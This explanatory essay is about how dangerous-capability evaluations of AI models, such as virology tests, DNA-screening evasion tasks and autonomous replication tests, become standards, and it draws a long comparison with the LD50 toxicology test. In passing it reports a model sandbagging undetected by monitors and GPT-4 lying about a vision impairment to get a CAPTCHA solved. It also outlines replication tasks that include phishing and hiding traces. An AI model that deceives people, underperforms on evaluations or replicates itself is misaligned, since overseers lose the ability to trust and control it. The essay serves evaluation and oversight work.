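# How dangerous-capability tests for AI become standards, and how to check that they stay valid

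## Dangerous-capability tests and what it means for a test to be valid

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, regardless of how the model normally behaves. Typical subjects are helping a novice make a pathogen, breaking into well-protected computer systems, and autonomous replication, in which a model obtains resources and runs copies of itself without human help. AI companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, and a few governments have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. Some tests have become standard, so people who rely on them, such as a regulator reading a company's safety report or a company choosing what to run on its next model, have to judge whether a given test deserves that trust.

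According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and whether it is depends on who is using the model. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment is little help to a person without centrifuges but may help a state that has them a good deal.

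Dangerous-capability tests are meant to measure what a model can do, whatever it normally does. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users find ways around the refusals, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version that lacks most of that training. They also work on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and training to bring out the most a model can do in a test.

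### The kinds of test, and who runs them

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of hard questions about laboratory virology, with images, and evaluators compare a model's score with human experts' scores. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risk, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of about 22%. SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer, so the score measures what the model knows, not what an ordinary user could get from it.

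In an agent task, the model receives tools and a goal and works through many steps alone. In one SecureBio task, the model must rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. In another, it must get DNA orders past the screening software meant to catch dangerous sequences. Most autonomous replication tests are also agent tasks.

In red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an attacker might. Experts in biology and chemistry did this for Anthropic's *System Card* on Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model in September 2026. They developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few living experts could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2.

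An uplift trial is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. It comes closest to measuring what people care about, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) frames as how much a model adds to a user's capacity to cause harm, but it is slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory, 77 with AI models and 76 with only the internet. Four of those with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the core steps of building a virus from genetic material. Because so few people succeeded, the result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The models also date from mid-2025 and are well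 behind those of late 2026.

The resources available to the comparison group can decide the outcome of such a trial. In one task of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based work, the researchers gave novices the paper that documents the method they needed, while the AI models had to find the literature themselves. The researchers acknowledge that this probably shrank the difference AI could make.

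Developers tend to start with cheap tests and move to more expensive ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's description of company practice, describes the usual sequence. A developer first checks whether the new model scores below an older one it already considers safe. If that comparison doesn't show that the new model is safe, the developer tests for "bottleneck" skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, that an attacker would need to succeed. If no bottleneck remains, the developer simulates a large part of the attack, for instance by having novices carry out a harmless version of the steps.

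At the end of 2026, developers still run most of these tests themselves. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outside evaluators get a few weeks of access. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio found that an early version with its external filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA screening, and OpenAI responded by supplying a version that refused them all. Other outside testers include METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do on their own, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) account of Anthropic's latest safety report, mentions both.

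### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or law requires stronger safeguards. Companies publish safety frameworks that usually describe these thresholds in words. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the handful of world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one. For the automated tests bearing on CB-1, Anthropic also states in advance of the results what performance it would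 consider notable:

| Test | Notable level | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (planning how to acquire a pathogen, from end to end) | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Evasion of DNA synthesis screening | all 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | all 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |

The model passed the mark on the virology tasks and the question set but fell far short on screening evasion. Anthropic wrote that nobody can say with full confidence that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 abilities, but treated the model as though it did. The matching safeguards include filters that check conversations in real time, controls on who may bypass the filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

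Anthropic decided that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Some evidence pointed the other way. In a 16-hour exercise, five biologists, each working alongside specialists in using AI, used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams and a defensive task, the exercise is weak evidence about weapons, but it shows how much judgement is needed to get from scores to a verdict. Anthropic applied extra biological safeguards even though it had decided that the model falls short of CB-2.

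Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, records the same two verdicts. When Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, Mowshowitz agreed that it does not reach CB-2 but objected that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed the answer. The objection is a good one, because although a threshold stated in words lets a company weigh all its evidence, outsiders can't check whether any test results could have forced it to decide differently.

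These verdicts affect who can use a model and how its developer secures it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI, which uses thresholds named High and Critical, treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra then announced the company's first Critical rating, meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly inside the company, encrypting its saved copies and monitoring everything it does there.

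A low score is harder to act on than a high one because a model may fail a dangerous task that it could solve under other conditions. It may have refused, been prompted badly, or lacked a tool that could be added later. It may also have underperformed deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to do so, could sandbag without its monitors detecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with added safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

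### The comparison with toxicology

In a toxicology test, researchers expose bacteria, cells or animals to a chemical under controlled conditions and record the damage to predict what the chemical would do to people. A test guideline is an agreed written protocol for such a test. The best-known guidelines come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Many toxicology tests are also regulatory defaults, meaning that an authority expects them unless the applicant justifies an alternative.

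Tests for dangerous AI capabilities resemble tests for carcinogens because both use a proxy to forecast a harm that no one may cause on purpose. The standard animal test for carcinogens takes more than two years and hundreds of rats and mice. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Bruce Ames introduced a two-day test in which a laboratory exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts the mutant colonies, on the reasoning that chemicals that damage DNA tend to cause cancer. Neither test measures cancer in people, and researchers may not feed people a suspected carcinogen to check the forecast. Likewise, AI evaluators may not let a novice release a pathogen to see whether a model helped. Both fields have to act on their forecasts without seeing them confirmed.

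The comparison is imperfect because a chemical stays the same across laboratories and decades, whereas developers replace their models within months. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Toxicology is a useful comparison because its record is long enough to show entrenchment, where a test stays in use because rules, data and habits depend on it, whatever the evidence for it. An entrenched test may be good, but its continued use is no longer evidence that it is. AI testing is younger, and developers can still drop tests easily. Anthropic, for instance, plans to retire the DNA screening test in the table above because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designed DNA would work in a living system. It reported the result once more for completeness. Anthropic could announce the plan in a sentence of its report, but retiring the test would have taken more than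 that if a law had named it.

### Repeating and predicting

A test is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated on the same thing. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the VCT, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, so the two models changed places. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and it is probably right, since both models score far above the experts' 0.221. But if a model scored near a threshold, a change this small could determine which side it fell on. Human ratings can vary much more. Two of the chemists who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0.

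A test can give consistent results and still mislead. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of validity from educational and psychological testing, which is whether evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test. In the paper's example, a model's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, a VCT score of 61% strongly supports the claim that a model answers virology questions better than most virologists, but it would take much more evidence to support the claim that the model would help a novice make a virus.

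That further claim depends on the test's predictive validity, which is how well its result predicts the outcome it is used to predict. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The 153 novices in the laboratory study showed no such advantage. At least for the models and people in those two studies, a company that measured only the writing would have overestimated how much a model helps with the laboratory work.

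To measure a test's predictive validity, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is an outcome or accepted test to compare it with. The evaluator can then calculate the test's sensitivity (the share of dangerous cases it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it clears). The reference standard is often only another proxy. For example, scientists checked the Ames test against results in rodents because direct observation had identified fewer than two dozen human carcinogens.

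The historian Colleen Lanier-Christensen, drawing on US Environmental Protection Agency documents, distinguishes method validation from model validation. Method validation checks whether laboratories get the same results. In a typical ring test, several laboratories follow the same protocol on identical samples, usually without knowing what the samples are. Model validation checks whether the result predicts the outcome of interest, such as cancer. ("Model" here means the bacterium or mouse that stands in for a person, not an AI model.) Passing one kind of validation does not guarantee passing the other. In a 1987 paper, Raymond Tennant and ten co-authors examined four quick laboratory tests, including the Ames test. All four gave reproducible results across laboratories, but they agreed with the rodent cancer test only about 60 to 70% of the time.

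The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers implement and score the same question sets inconsistently, which is a failure of method validation, and that they often do too little to check whether the scores measure the intended ability. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), predicting real-world behaviour and harm from test results is still difficult, partly because real tasks have fuzzy goals and happen in settings that are hard to imitate in a test.

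### Questions to ask about a standard test

Someone who has to judge a test of this kind can work through six questions.

1. How did the test get its place? Evidence that it predicts harm is one route. Others are that it was cheap, that it was available when a rule needed something to cite, or that a respected laboratory used it first. The answer shows how much the test's standing is worth as evidence.
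2. Does it repeat? Different teams should get about the same result on the same model, and the remaining spread should be small beside the distance to the threshold.
3. Does it predict? This means naming the outcome first. "Biological risk" is too vague to check, while "a novice completes these laboratory steps" is something a trial can count.
4. What have people checked it against? If the reference standard is a panel of experts or another test, its errors pass into the verdict on the new one.
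5. Who re-examines it, and what would make them do so? Revalidation is a fresh check, after adoption, that a test still supports the conclusions drawn from it. AI tests need it often because of saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart or rules anything out.
6. Do the rules allow it to change? The European Union's AI Act already refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by risk, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out. A regulator who learns that a benchmark has stopped working needs some way to replace it, and developers need to know what will count in the meantime.

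## How toxicology tests became regulatory defaults

Surviving documents usually show how a test became a regulatory default. An auditor can start with the publication that introduced the test and note what its inventor intended it for, then find the first rules that required it, the early criticisms, and any decision to revise or drop it. The test for LD50, the dose of a substance that kills half of a group of animals, is a good example because its documents run from 1927 to its removal from the international guidelines in 2002.

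### A method for standardising drugs

In the 1920s, chemists could not purify some potent drugs, including insulin and digitalis (a heart medicine made from foxgloves), so batches varied in strength. According to *Biological assays with special reference to biological standards*, international conferences in 1923 and 1925 adopted reference standards for both drugs. Laboratories compared a batch with the standard by measuring its effect on animals. Researchers often expressed toxicity as a "minimal lethal dose".

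*The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (Trevan, 1927) pointed out that "minimal lethal dose" had no fixed meaning. Some researchers used it for the dose that kills an occasional animal and others for the dose that kills every animal. The larger dose was 4.8 times the smaller for digitalis in frogs and about 20 times for dysentery toxin in mice. Trevan, who worked at the Wellcome Physiological Research Laboratories in England, proposed reporting the median lethal dose instead and abbreviated it LD50. A laboratory could find it by trying a few doses near the middle of the range, without mapping the whole curve of deaths against dose.

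Trevan also calculated how precision depends on the number of animals. If a laboratory gives each of N animals exactly the LD50, each animal has a one-in-two chance of dying, and the number of deaths varies between groups with a standard deviation of √(N × ½ × ½). For 30 mice, that is 2.74. Three standard deviations either side of the expected 15 deaths gives a range of about 7 to 23, so the same dose could kill about a quarter of the mice in one group and three-quarters in another. Halving that range, measured as a percentage of the group, takes four times as many animals.

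Using many animals was reasonable for standardising digitalis. Pillai, Kobayashi and colleagues explain in *John William Trevan's concept of Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)* that the dose that treats a patient is close to the dose that poisons one, so a batch's strength has to be right. For a solvent or a weedkiller, people mostly want to know roughly how dangerous an accidental mouthful would be. Testing more rats makes the figure for rats more precise but does not reduce the uncertainty in applying it to people.

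Toxicologists nevertheless carried the method over to other chemicals. In 1960s experiments described by Pillai and colleagues, researchers gave rats powdered iron at 11 dose levels and arrived at an LD50 of 98.6 grams per kilogram, about a tenth of the animal's own weight. Researchers also determined an LD50 for distilled water. *Significance of the LD50-test for the toxicological evaluation of chemical substances* (Zbinden and Flury-Roversi, 1981) reported that the test was part of practically all government guidelines for testing chemicals. An auditor should look closely at this kind of transfer, because Trevan's good evidence that an LD50 measures the strength of a drug batch is not evidence that it predicts poisoning in people.

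### From criticism to deletion

The Swiss toxicologist Gerhard Zbinden called the LD50 test a "wasteful endeavor" in 1973, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trying to move away from animal testing*, and repeatedly objected that the lethal dose in animals is a poor guide to the lethal dose in people. In a 1981 review, Zbinden and Flury-Roversi argued that an LD50 is not a biological constant, because it varies with the animals' strain, age, sex and diet, and with temperature, caging and season. Using more animals makes a single experiment more precise but does not remove this variation. Zbinden and Flury-Roversi considered the approximate LD50 that several simpler methods gave, using fewer animals, good enough for most purposes. They wanted to replace the standard test in rodents and to reassess every toxicology test periodically.

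A month later, on May 12, 1981, the OECD adopted the LD50 test as Guideline 401, part of its first set of test guidelines. The guideline reduced the number of animals used in each test. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014*, report that a test had used up to 150 animals and that Guideline 401 standardised the number at 45. The OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001), which went to its governing Council, instead gives 30 for the original guideline and 20 after a 1987 revision.

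Critics had hoped for much faster change. Rowan (1983), in *The LD50*, wrote that animal welfare groups and many toxicologists wanted a rough estimate, from as few as six animals, to replace the test within a year. Regulators still wanted a figure with confidence limits, which Rowan compared to measuring with a ruler marked in centimetres and reporting the answer to three decimal places. The critics first got a revision instead of a replacement. Zbinden promoted a revision in 1986 on behalf of the Swiss veterinary authorities, according to the 3R Research Foundation Switzerland, and the OECD cut the number of animals to 20 the next year.

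Replacements were already in development. In 1985 a researcher named Bruce proposed using an up-and-down procedure for acute toxicity, according to the OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001) guideline for that method. The laboratory doses one animal at a time, raising the dose if the last animal survived and lowering it if the animal died. The OECD adopted its first alternative, the fixed dose procedure, which relies on clear signs of poisoning instead of deaths, in July 1992, according to its *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001) guideline for that procedure. A third method, the acute toxic class method, doses animals in groups of three.

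| Procedure | Animals per test |
|---|---|
| LD50 test before 1981 | up to 150 |
| Guideline 401, 1981 | 45 or 30 (accounts differ) |
| Guideline 401, revised 1987 | at least 20 |
| Fixed dose procedure | usually 5 to 7 |
| Acute toxic class method | 7 on average |
| Up-and-down procedure | 6 to 9 on average |

The figures for the three newer methods come from the OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001). Luechtefeld and colleagues give a slightly higher range for these methods, 8 to 12.

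Guideline 401 stayed in force for ten years after the first alternative became available. In June 1999, delegates from the member countries concluded that the alternatives could not yet supply all the data that regulators used. They agreed to delete Guideline 401 once revised versions of the alternatives could supply that data, and announced the agreement in November 2000. The Council was due to adopt the revised methods in December 2001, and the deletion took effect on December 17, 2002.

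The OECD said it withdrew the original test for animal welfare reasons, and it described the test as scientifically sound. The withdrawal was therefore not an official finding that the test predicted badly, although Zbinden had criticized it on scientific grounds. An auditor who learns that an authority has dropped a test still has to find out why.

Twelve years later, most of the oral toxicity studies on file in the European Union were still based on the deleted guideline. Luechtefeld and colleagues extracted 13,832 studies, covering 8,568 substances, from companies' registrations under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, up to December 2014. Guideline 401 accounted for 75% of them. The fixed dose and acute toxic class methods accounted for 11% each, and the up-and-down procedure for 1.5%.

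Most of the studies behind the 75% are probably old ones that companies reused, so the figure doesn't show that laboratories ignored the deletion. The OECD's decision kept studies acceptable if they had begun before the cut-off date, and European guidance tells companies to gather existing data before they run new tests. Reusing old studies is also better than killing more animals to repeat them.

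Regulators kept requiring the result after the OECD deleted a protocol for obtaining it. REACH still normally requires an acute oral toxicity study for a substance that a company makes or imports at one tonne a year or more (Pistollato, Madia and colleagues, 2021, *Current EU regulatory requirements for the assessment of chemicals and cosmetic products*). Drug regulators went further than the OECD, and in 2009 they removed the requirement for a conventional single-dose toxicity test before the first trials in people. According to NC3Rs, a British organisation that works to reduce animal testing, they did so after AstraZeneca and 17 other companies pooled their data. The data showed that the test had little value for finding damage to major organs or for setting doses in later studies, and that companies could get the information from other studies they already ran.

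### What holds a test in place

The biggest obstacle to deleting Guideline 401 was that other rules used its result. EU law uses numerical cut-offs to sort chemicals into four categories of acute toxicity, which determine label warnings such as "Fatal if swallowed" and affect worker protection and transport rules. The European Commission (2014) named classification and labelling as one of the main reasons for running acute toxicity tests. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) points to federal rules that define "toxic" and "highly toxic" for each route of exposure. Some authorities also calculated a mixture's toxicity from a weighted average of its ingredients' LD50s, and that formula doesn't work with a test that yields only a range.

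An auditor can detect this kind of dependence by searching laws, contracts and company policies for the test's name, units and cut-offs, then checking whether any other kind of result would meet the requirement. The OECD countries did something similar with a questionnaire before they deleted Guideline 401. They then revised the three successor guidelines to fit an agreed international set of LD50 cut-offs, so laboratories could stop running the old test without anyone having to redesign the labels. European guidance has since stopped treating an exact LD50 as essential. An AI law that set its threshold as a score on the Virology Capabilities Test would create the same kind of dependence.

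Another useful check is whether the classification would change without the test. For acute toxicity through the skin, the OECD cites analyses of hundreds of pesticide ingredients and thousands of industrial chemicals. In more than 98% of cases, the oral result led to the same classification as the skin result or a stricter one. A routine skin test therefore adds very little to the classification, even if it is accurate.

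Old data also keep a test in use, because a new method has no archive of past results. Regulators use past LD50s to compare substances and to estimate a chemical's toxicity from related chemicals without more testing. One sign of this is that people defend the test by citing how many results are on file instead of what those results predict. An auditor can measure the dependence as the share of current decisions that rely on the test's results, as with the 75% in the EU files, and can ask whether anyone has worked out how to translate between the old test's results and a new method's.

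For oral toxicity, results from one test guideline translate moderately well to another. Luechtefeld and colleagues looked at substances that laboratories had tested under more than one guideline and checked whether the results fell on the same side of 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. Any two guidelines agreed at least 75% of the time, but chance could account for much of that agreement. About 77% of all the substances in the EU files lie on the less toxic side, and if the same held for the retested substances, two unrelated tests would agree about 64% of the time. Regulators therefore had some reason to be careful about mixing old and new results.

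Mutual acceptance of data gives companies a commercial reason to use the tests on the OECD's list. Under this system, which dates from the same day as Guideline 401, member countries accept one another's safety studies if the laboratory followed an OECD guideline and good laboratory practice. A company can run one study and submit it in every member country. If it prefers an unlisted method, it may have to run the listed one as well, so few companies have a reason to be the first to switch. An auditor can ask whether an authority could refuse a study that used a different test without considering the study's quality. If so, the listed test is the default partly because it is listed.

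Good laboratory practice is a set of rules for how laboratories keep records, maintain equipment, store chemicals and house animals. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators in all OECD countries require it. Companies registering drugs and pesticides in the United States need several toxicity studies that comply with it and that often follow OECD or similar guidelines, as *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (National Academies, 2023) explains. These rules help to show that a laboratory did what it reported, but a study can satisfy all of them and still measure the wrong thing. They also favour established tests, because new methods often begin in university laboratories that don't follow them. An auditor should check whether any of an authority's criteria for accepting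 a study concern how well the test predicts harm. If they all concern procedure, the authority will favour a well-documented study of a poor test over a less formal study that bears more directly on the harm.

Many companies buy their toxicology from contract laboratories, which have the staff, animal rooms and past control data for the tests they sell. The LD50 was a large part of this work, and Luechtefeld and colleagues write that it accounted for about a third of the animals used in toxicology in the 1990s. If many laboratories offer an old test and only a few offer its replacement, an auditor can see this obstacle to change in price lists and waiting times. The obstacle seems to have been minor for Guideline 401. The OECD allowed one year for laboratories and governments to learn the revised methods, whereas expert meetings on how those methods could meet regulators' data needs had run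 from 1998 to 2000.

Fear of lawsuits can keep a test in use even where no regulator wants it. *Rodent LD50 Tests* quotes a 1983 report by the Humane Society of the United States, which alleged that companies ran the LD50 test so they could show evidence of safety testing if an injured customer sued. The Humane Society opposed the test, so its account of companies' motives is weak evidence on its own. But the test remained a mainstay even though the US Food and Drug Administration was discouraging it by 1987. An auditor should look for companies that keep running a test after the regulator has told them they needn't, and should ask their lawyers as well as their toxicologists why.

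Scientists judge new tests by how well they agree with the old one, and this is the hardest mechanism to notice. The OECD's guidance on the three replacements compares them with the "true" LD50, meaning the value from Guideline 401. A joint US and European study, described by the EU's Joint Research Centre, used 72 chemicals to test how well a cell-based method predicted LD50s in rodents. NICEATM-ICCVAM, the US programme for evaluating alternative methods, includes serving as a standard for alternatives in its list of uses for acute oral toxicity results. A method that predicted human poisoning better than rat tests do would therefore score lower wherever rats and people differ.

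To find this problem, an auditor has to read the new test's validation study and identify which results the researchers treated as correct. If those came from the old test, the auditor should check how often the old test gives the same result when repeated. Karmaus and colleagues argue that a new method shouldn't be expected to match animal results more closely than a repeat of the same animal study would. The auditor should also ask whether anyone has compared the old test's results with what happens in people. AI evaluators could create the same problem if they approved new biology tests based on whether those tests ranked models in the same order as an existing question set.

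### Adoption by precedent

New toxicology methods have to be validated. In their 2026 review, Karmaus and colleagues write that animal guideline studies largely have not been, and that authorities adopted them on historical precedent. The review draws on 27 publications that measured how repeatable such studies are. For most of the tests with numerical results, they write, nobody had analysed repeatability across a range of chemicals before the guidelines were accepted.

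The claim about precedent has less evidence behind it than the review's other claims. Karmaus and colleagues support it with a 2023 conference poster whose lead author also co-wrote the review, so it is better treated as expert judgement than as a count of how each guideline was adopted. It fits the history of the LD50 test, which was already in nearly all government guidelines when the OECD adopted it.

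Regulators had a sensible reason for relying on precedent. The National Academies notes that animal tests were the best option when they began, since no other kind of toxicity test was technically feasible, and that people could reasonably expect effects in animals to be relevant to humans. This reliance became a problem once other methods were possible. Risk assessors still presume that harm in mammals predicts harm in people unless they have evidence to the contrary, and some legal frameworks require data from "intact animals". Developers of new methods often have to prove that theirs are "equivalent or better", even when nobody has established how good the older test is.

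An auditor can check whether a test was adopted by precedent by asking for a validation study that predates the decision to adopt it. If the auditor instead receives a list of other authorities that use the test, those authorities may have copied one another. A test that nobody has validated may still work, and Karmaus and colleagues warn against treating variable results as proof that a test is invalid.

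### The case for standard tests

Preventing fraud was one good reason to standardise toxicology tests. In the 1970s, US investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory, had fabricated results in safety studies of drugs and pesticides. Good laboratory practice rules were largely a response to such abuses. When a laboratory must follow a written protocol and record every step, an inspector can compare what it reported with what it did. This check matters most when the organisation running a test gains from a favourable result, as AI developers do when they test their own models.

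A common protocol also makes results comparable. Zbinden and Flury-Roversi, despite their criticism, accepted that standardising the animals and experimental conditions reduces the variation in LD50s, though it never removes it. Without some such agreement, a regulator can't tell whether one chemical looks more toxic than another because it is more toxic or because its laboratory used older rats. Luechtefeld and colleagues could compare thousands of studies only because so many laboratories had followed the same few numbered guidelines.

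Shared tests also save animals and money. If two countries require different protocols, a company has to test the same chemical twice. The OECD credits its harmonised guidelines with avoiding this duplicate work and removing a barrier to trade. The 1981 guideline did much to entrench the LD50 test, but it also ended the practice of using up to 150 animals for it.

The common list also gave the OECD a way to remove the test. After December 17, 2002, member countries no longer had to accept new studies under Guideline 401, and a company that ran one risked having to repeat the work with another method. Until then, the arrangement had discouraged companies from leaving the test. If every country had kept its own version, critics would have had to persuade each one separately.

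## How autonomous replication tests became a standard check on AI models

Autonomous replication tests became standard far faster than the LD50 test did. ARC Evals, a small nonprofit team, ran the first well-known one on GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. By May 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all included autonomous replication in their safety policies, though by October 2024 Anthropic had begun to give it less weight.

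Evaluators test whether a model can replicate because such a model could keep operating after its developer tried to shut it down. In 2023 evaluators knew of no model that had done this, so they had no real cases to check a test against.

### The assessment of GPT-4

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the parent organisation of ARC Evals, early access to several versions of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether the program, given a rented cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces on its current server and hiring people through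 the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit.

In the first prominent use of the test, ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating, and OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet capable of it. According to the report, however, ARC would have to test the released version, with fine-tuning, before anyone could make a "reliable judgement" about it. ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model, which might have improved its performance, and never had the released version, which solved problems better and could handle longer texts.

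In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of websites, and asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. The episode is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could plan this alone. But the help makes the overall verdict more convincing, because the model failed to replicate even with guidance.

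### Twelve tasks

ARC Evals soon published a method that others could copy. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. They defined it as acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and adapting to new challenges in the wild. They built four agents, each a language model connected to tools, and gave them 12 tasks, each scored as complete, partially complete or not complete. The easiest tasks involved simply retrieving text. Harder ones included installing GPT-J, an open-source model, on a server and fine-tuning a language model. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the others.

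Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks easier than real replication. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2023, summarises the reasoning: an agent capable of ARA should be able to perform almost all of the tasks. An agent that fails most of them is therefore probably incapable of ARA, but passing them all does not show that an agent is capable. This is a sensible design for a low-effort first screen, but it depends on two assumptions.

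One assumption is that a model must be able to do these tasks to replicate. Some tasks look necessary, such as getting a language model to run on a new machine, but others are only one of several routes. For example, a model that finds a password on a badly secured server doesn't need to phish anyone. The other assumption is that the testers brought out the best the model could do, which Kinniment and colleagues openly doubted. They expected fine-tuning to produce much more competent agents, even if it had nothing to do with replication, and wrote that their tests could not rule out autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in near-future agents. ARC Evals called the work a pilot study.

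At this stage, the evidence for the test's predictive validity was an argument about what replication involves. The argument was reasonable, but it did not establish what score should worry a company.

### Three companies adopt the idea

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in September 2023, counted early signs of autonomous replication as one trigger for stronger safeguards. It defined those signs as a 50% success rate across a set of tasks. The figure is best understood as a precaution, because nobody had data relating success on half the tasks to a model's chance of replicating outside a test.

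In the same month, ARC Evals published a post describing the basic components of such policies and why it found them promising, according to METR's list of past publications. (ARC Evals left ARC that autumn and took the name METR in December.) ARC Evals already had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models. The same small organisation had designed the test, worked as an evaluator for two companies and promoted the kind of policy that relied on the test. This overlap was not sinister, because few other people knew how to do the work in 2023. But if an auditor finds the test in a company's policy, an evaluator's report and a policy proposal, all three may reflect this one organisation's opinion.

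OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's description of a critical risk: "self-replication with minimal human instruction". Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models on what it called self-proliferation. In May 2024, its Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold for models that can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

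The companies also used similar tasks. Pan and colleagues, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, lined up the main replication tests step by step and added their own:

| Step | ARC Evals, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2024 | Fudan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Amazon cloud account | Google cloud account | Bitcoin wallet | Simulated cloud login |
| Language model to install | GPT-J | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | The tested model itself |
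| Agent software to install | The agent's own construction | An existing web-browsing agent | None | The tested system's own |

In every test except Fudan's, the model being tested installed a different, freely available model, because companies do not want a test to end with their own model running on an outside server. A pass would therefore have shown that the model could set up a language model, but not that it could obtain and copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

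At the time, no model passed these tests. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in none of 100 trials on the replication tasks, although it completed some of the steps within them. One task was to load an open-source language model through a cloud account so that other programs could use it. Another was to build simple software that relays requests to OpenAI's models and could be used for fraud. If the trials were independent, 100 failures imply with 95% confidence that the average success rate was below about 3%. That bound applies only to those tasks with the tools OpenAI provided, and does not estimate how likely GPT-4o is to replicate autonomously.

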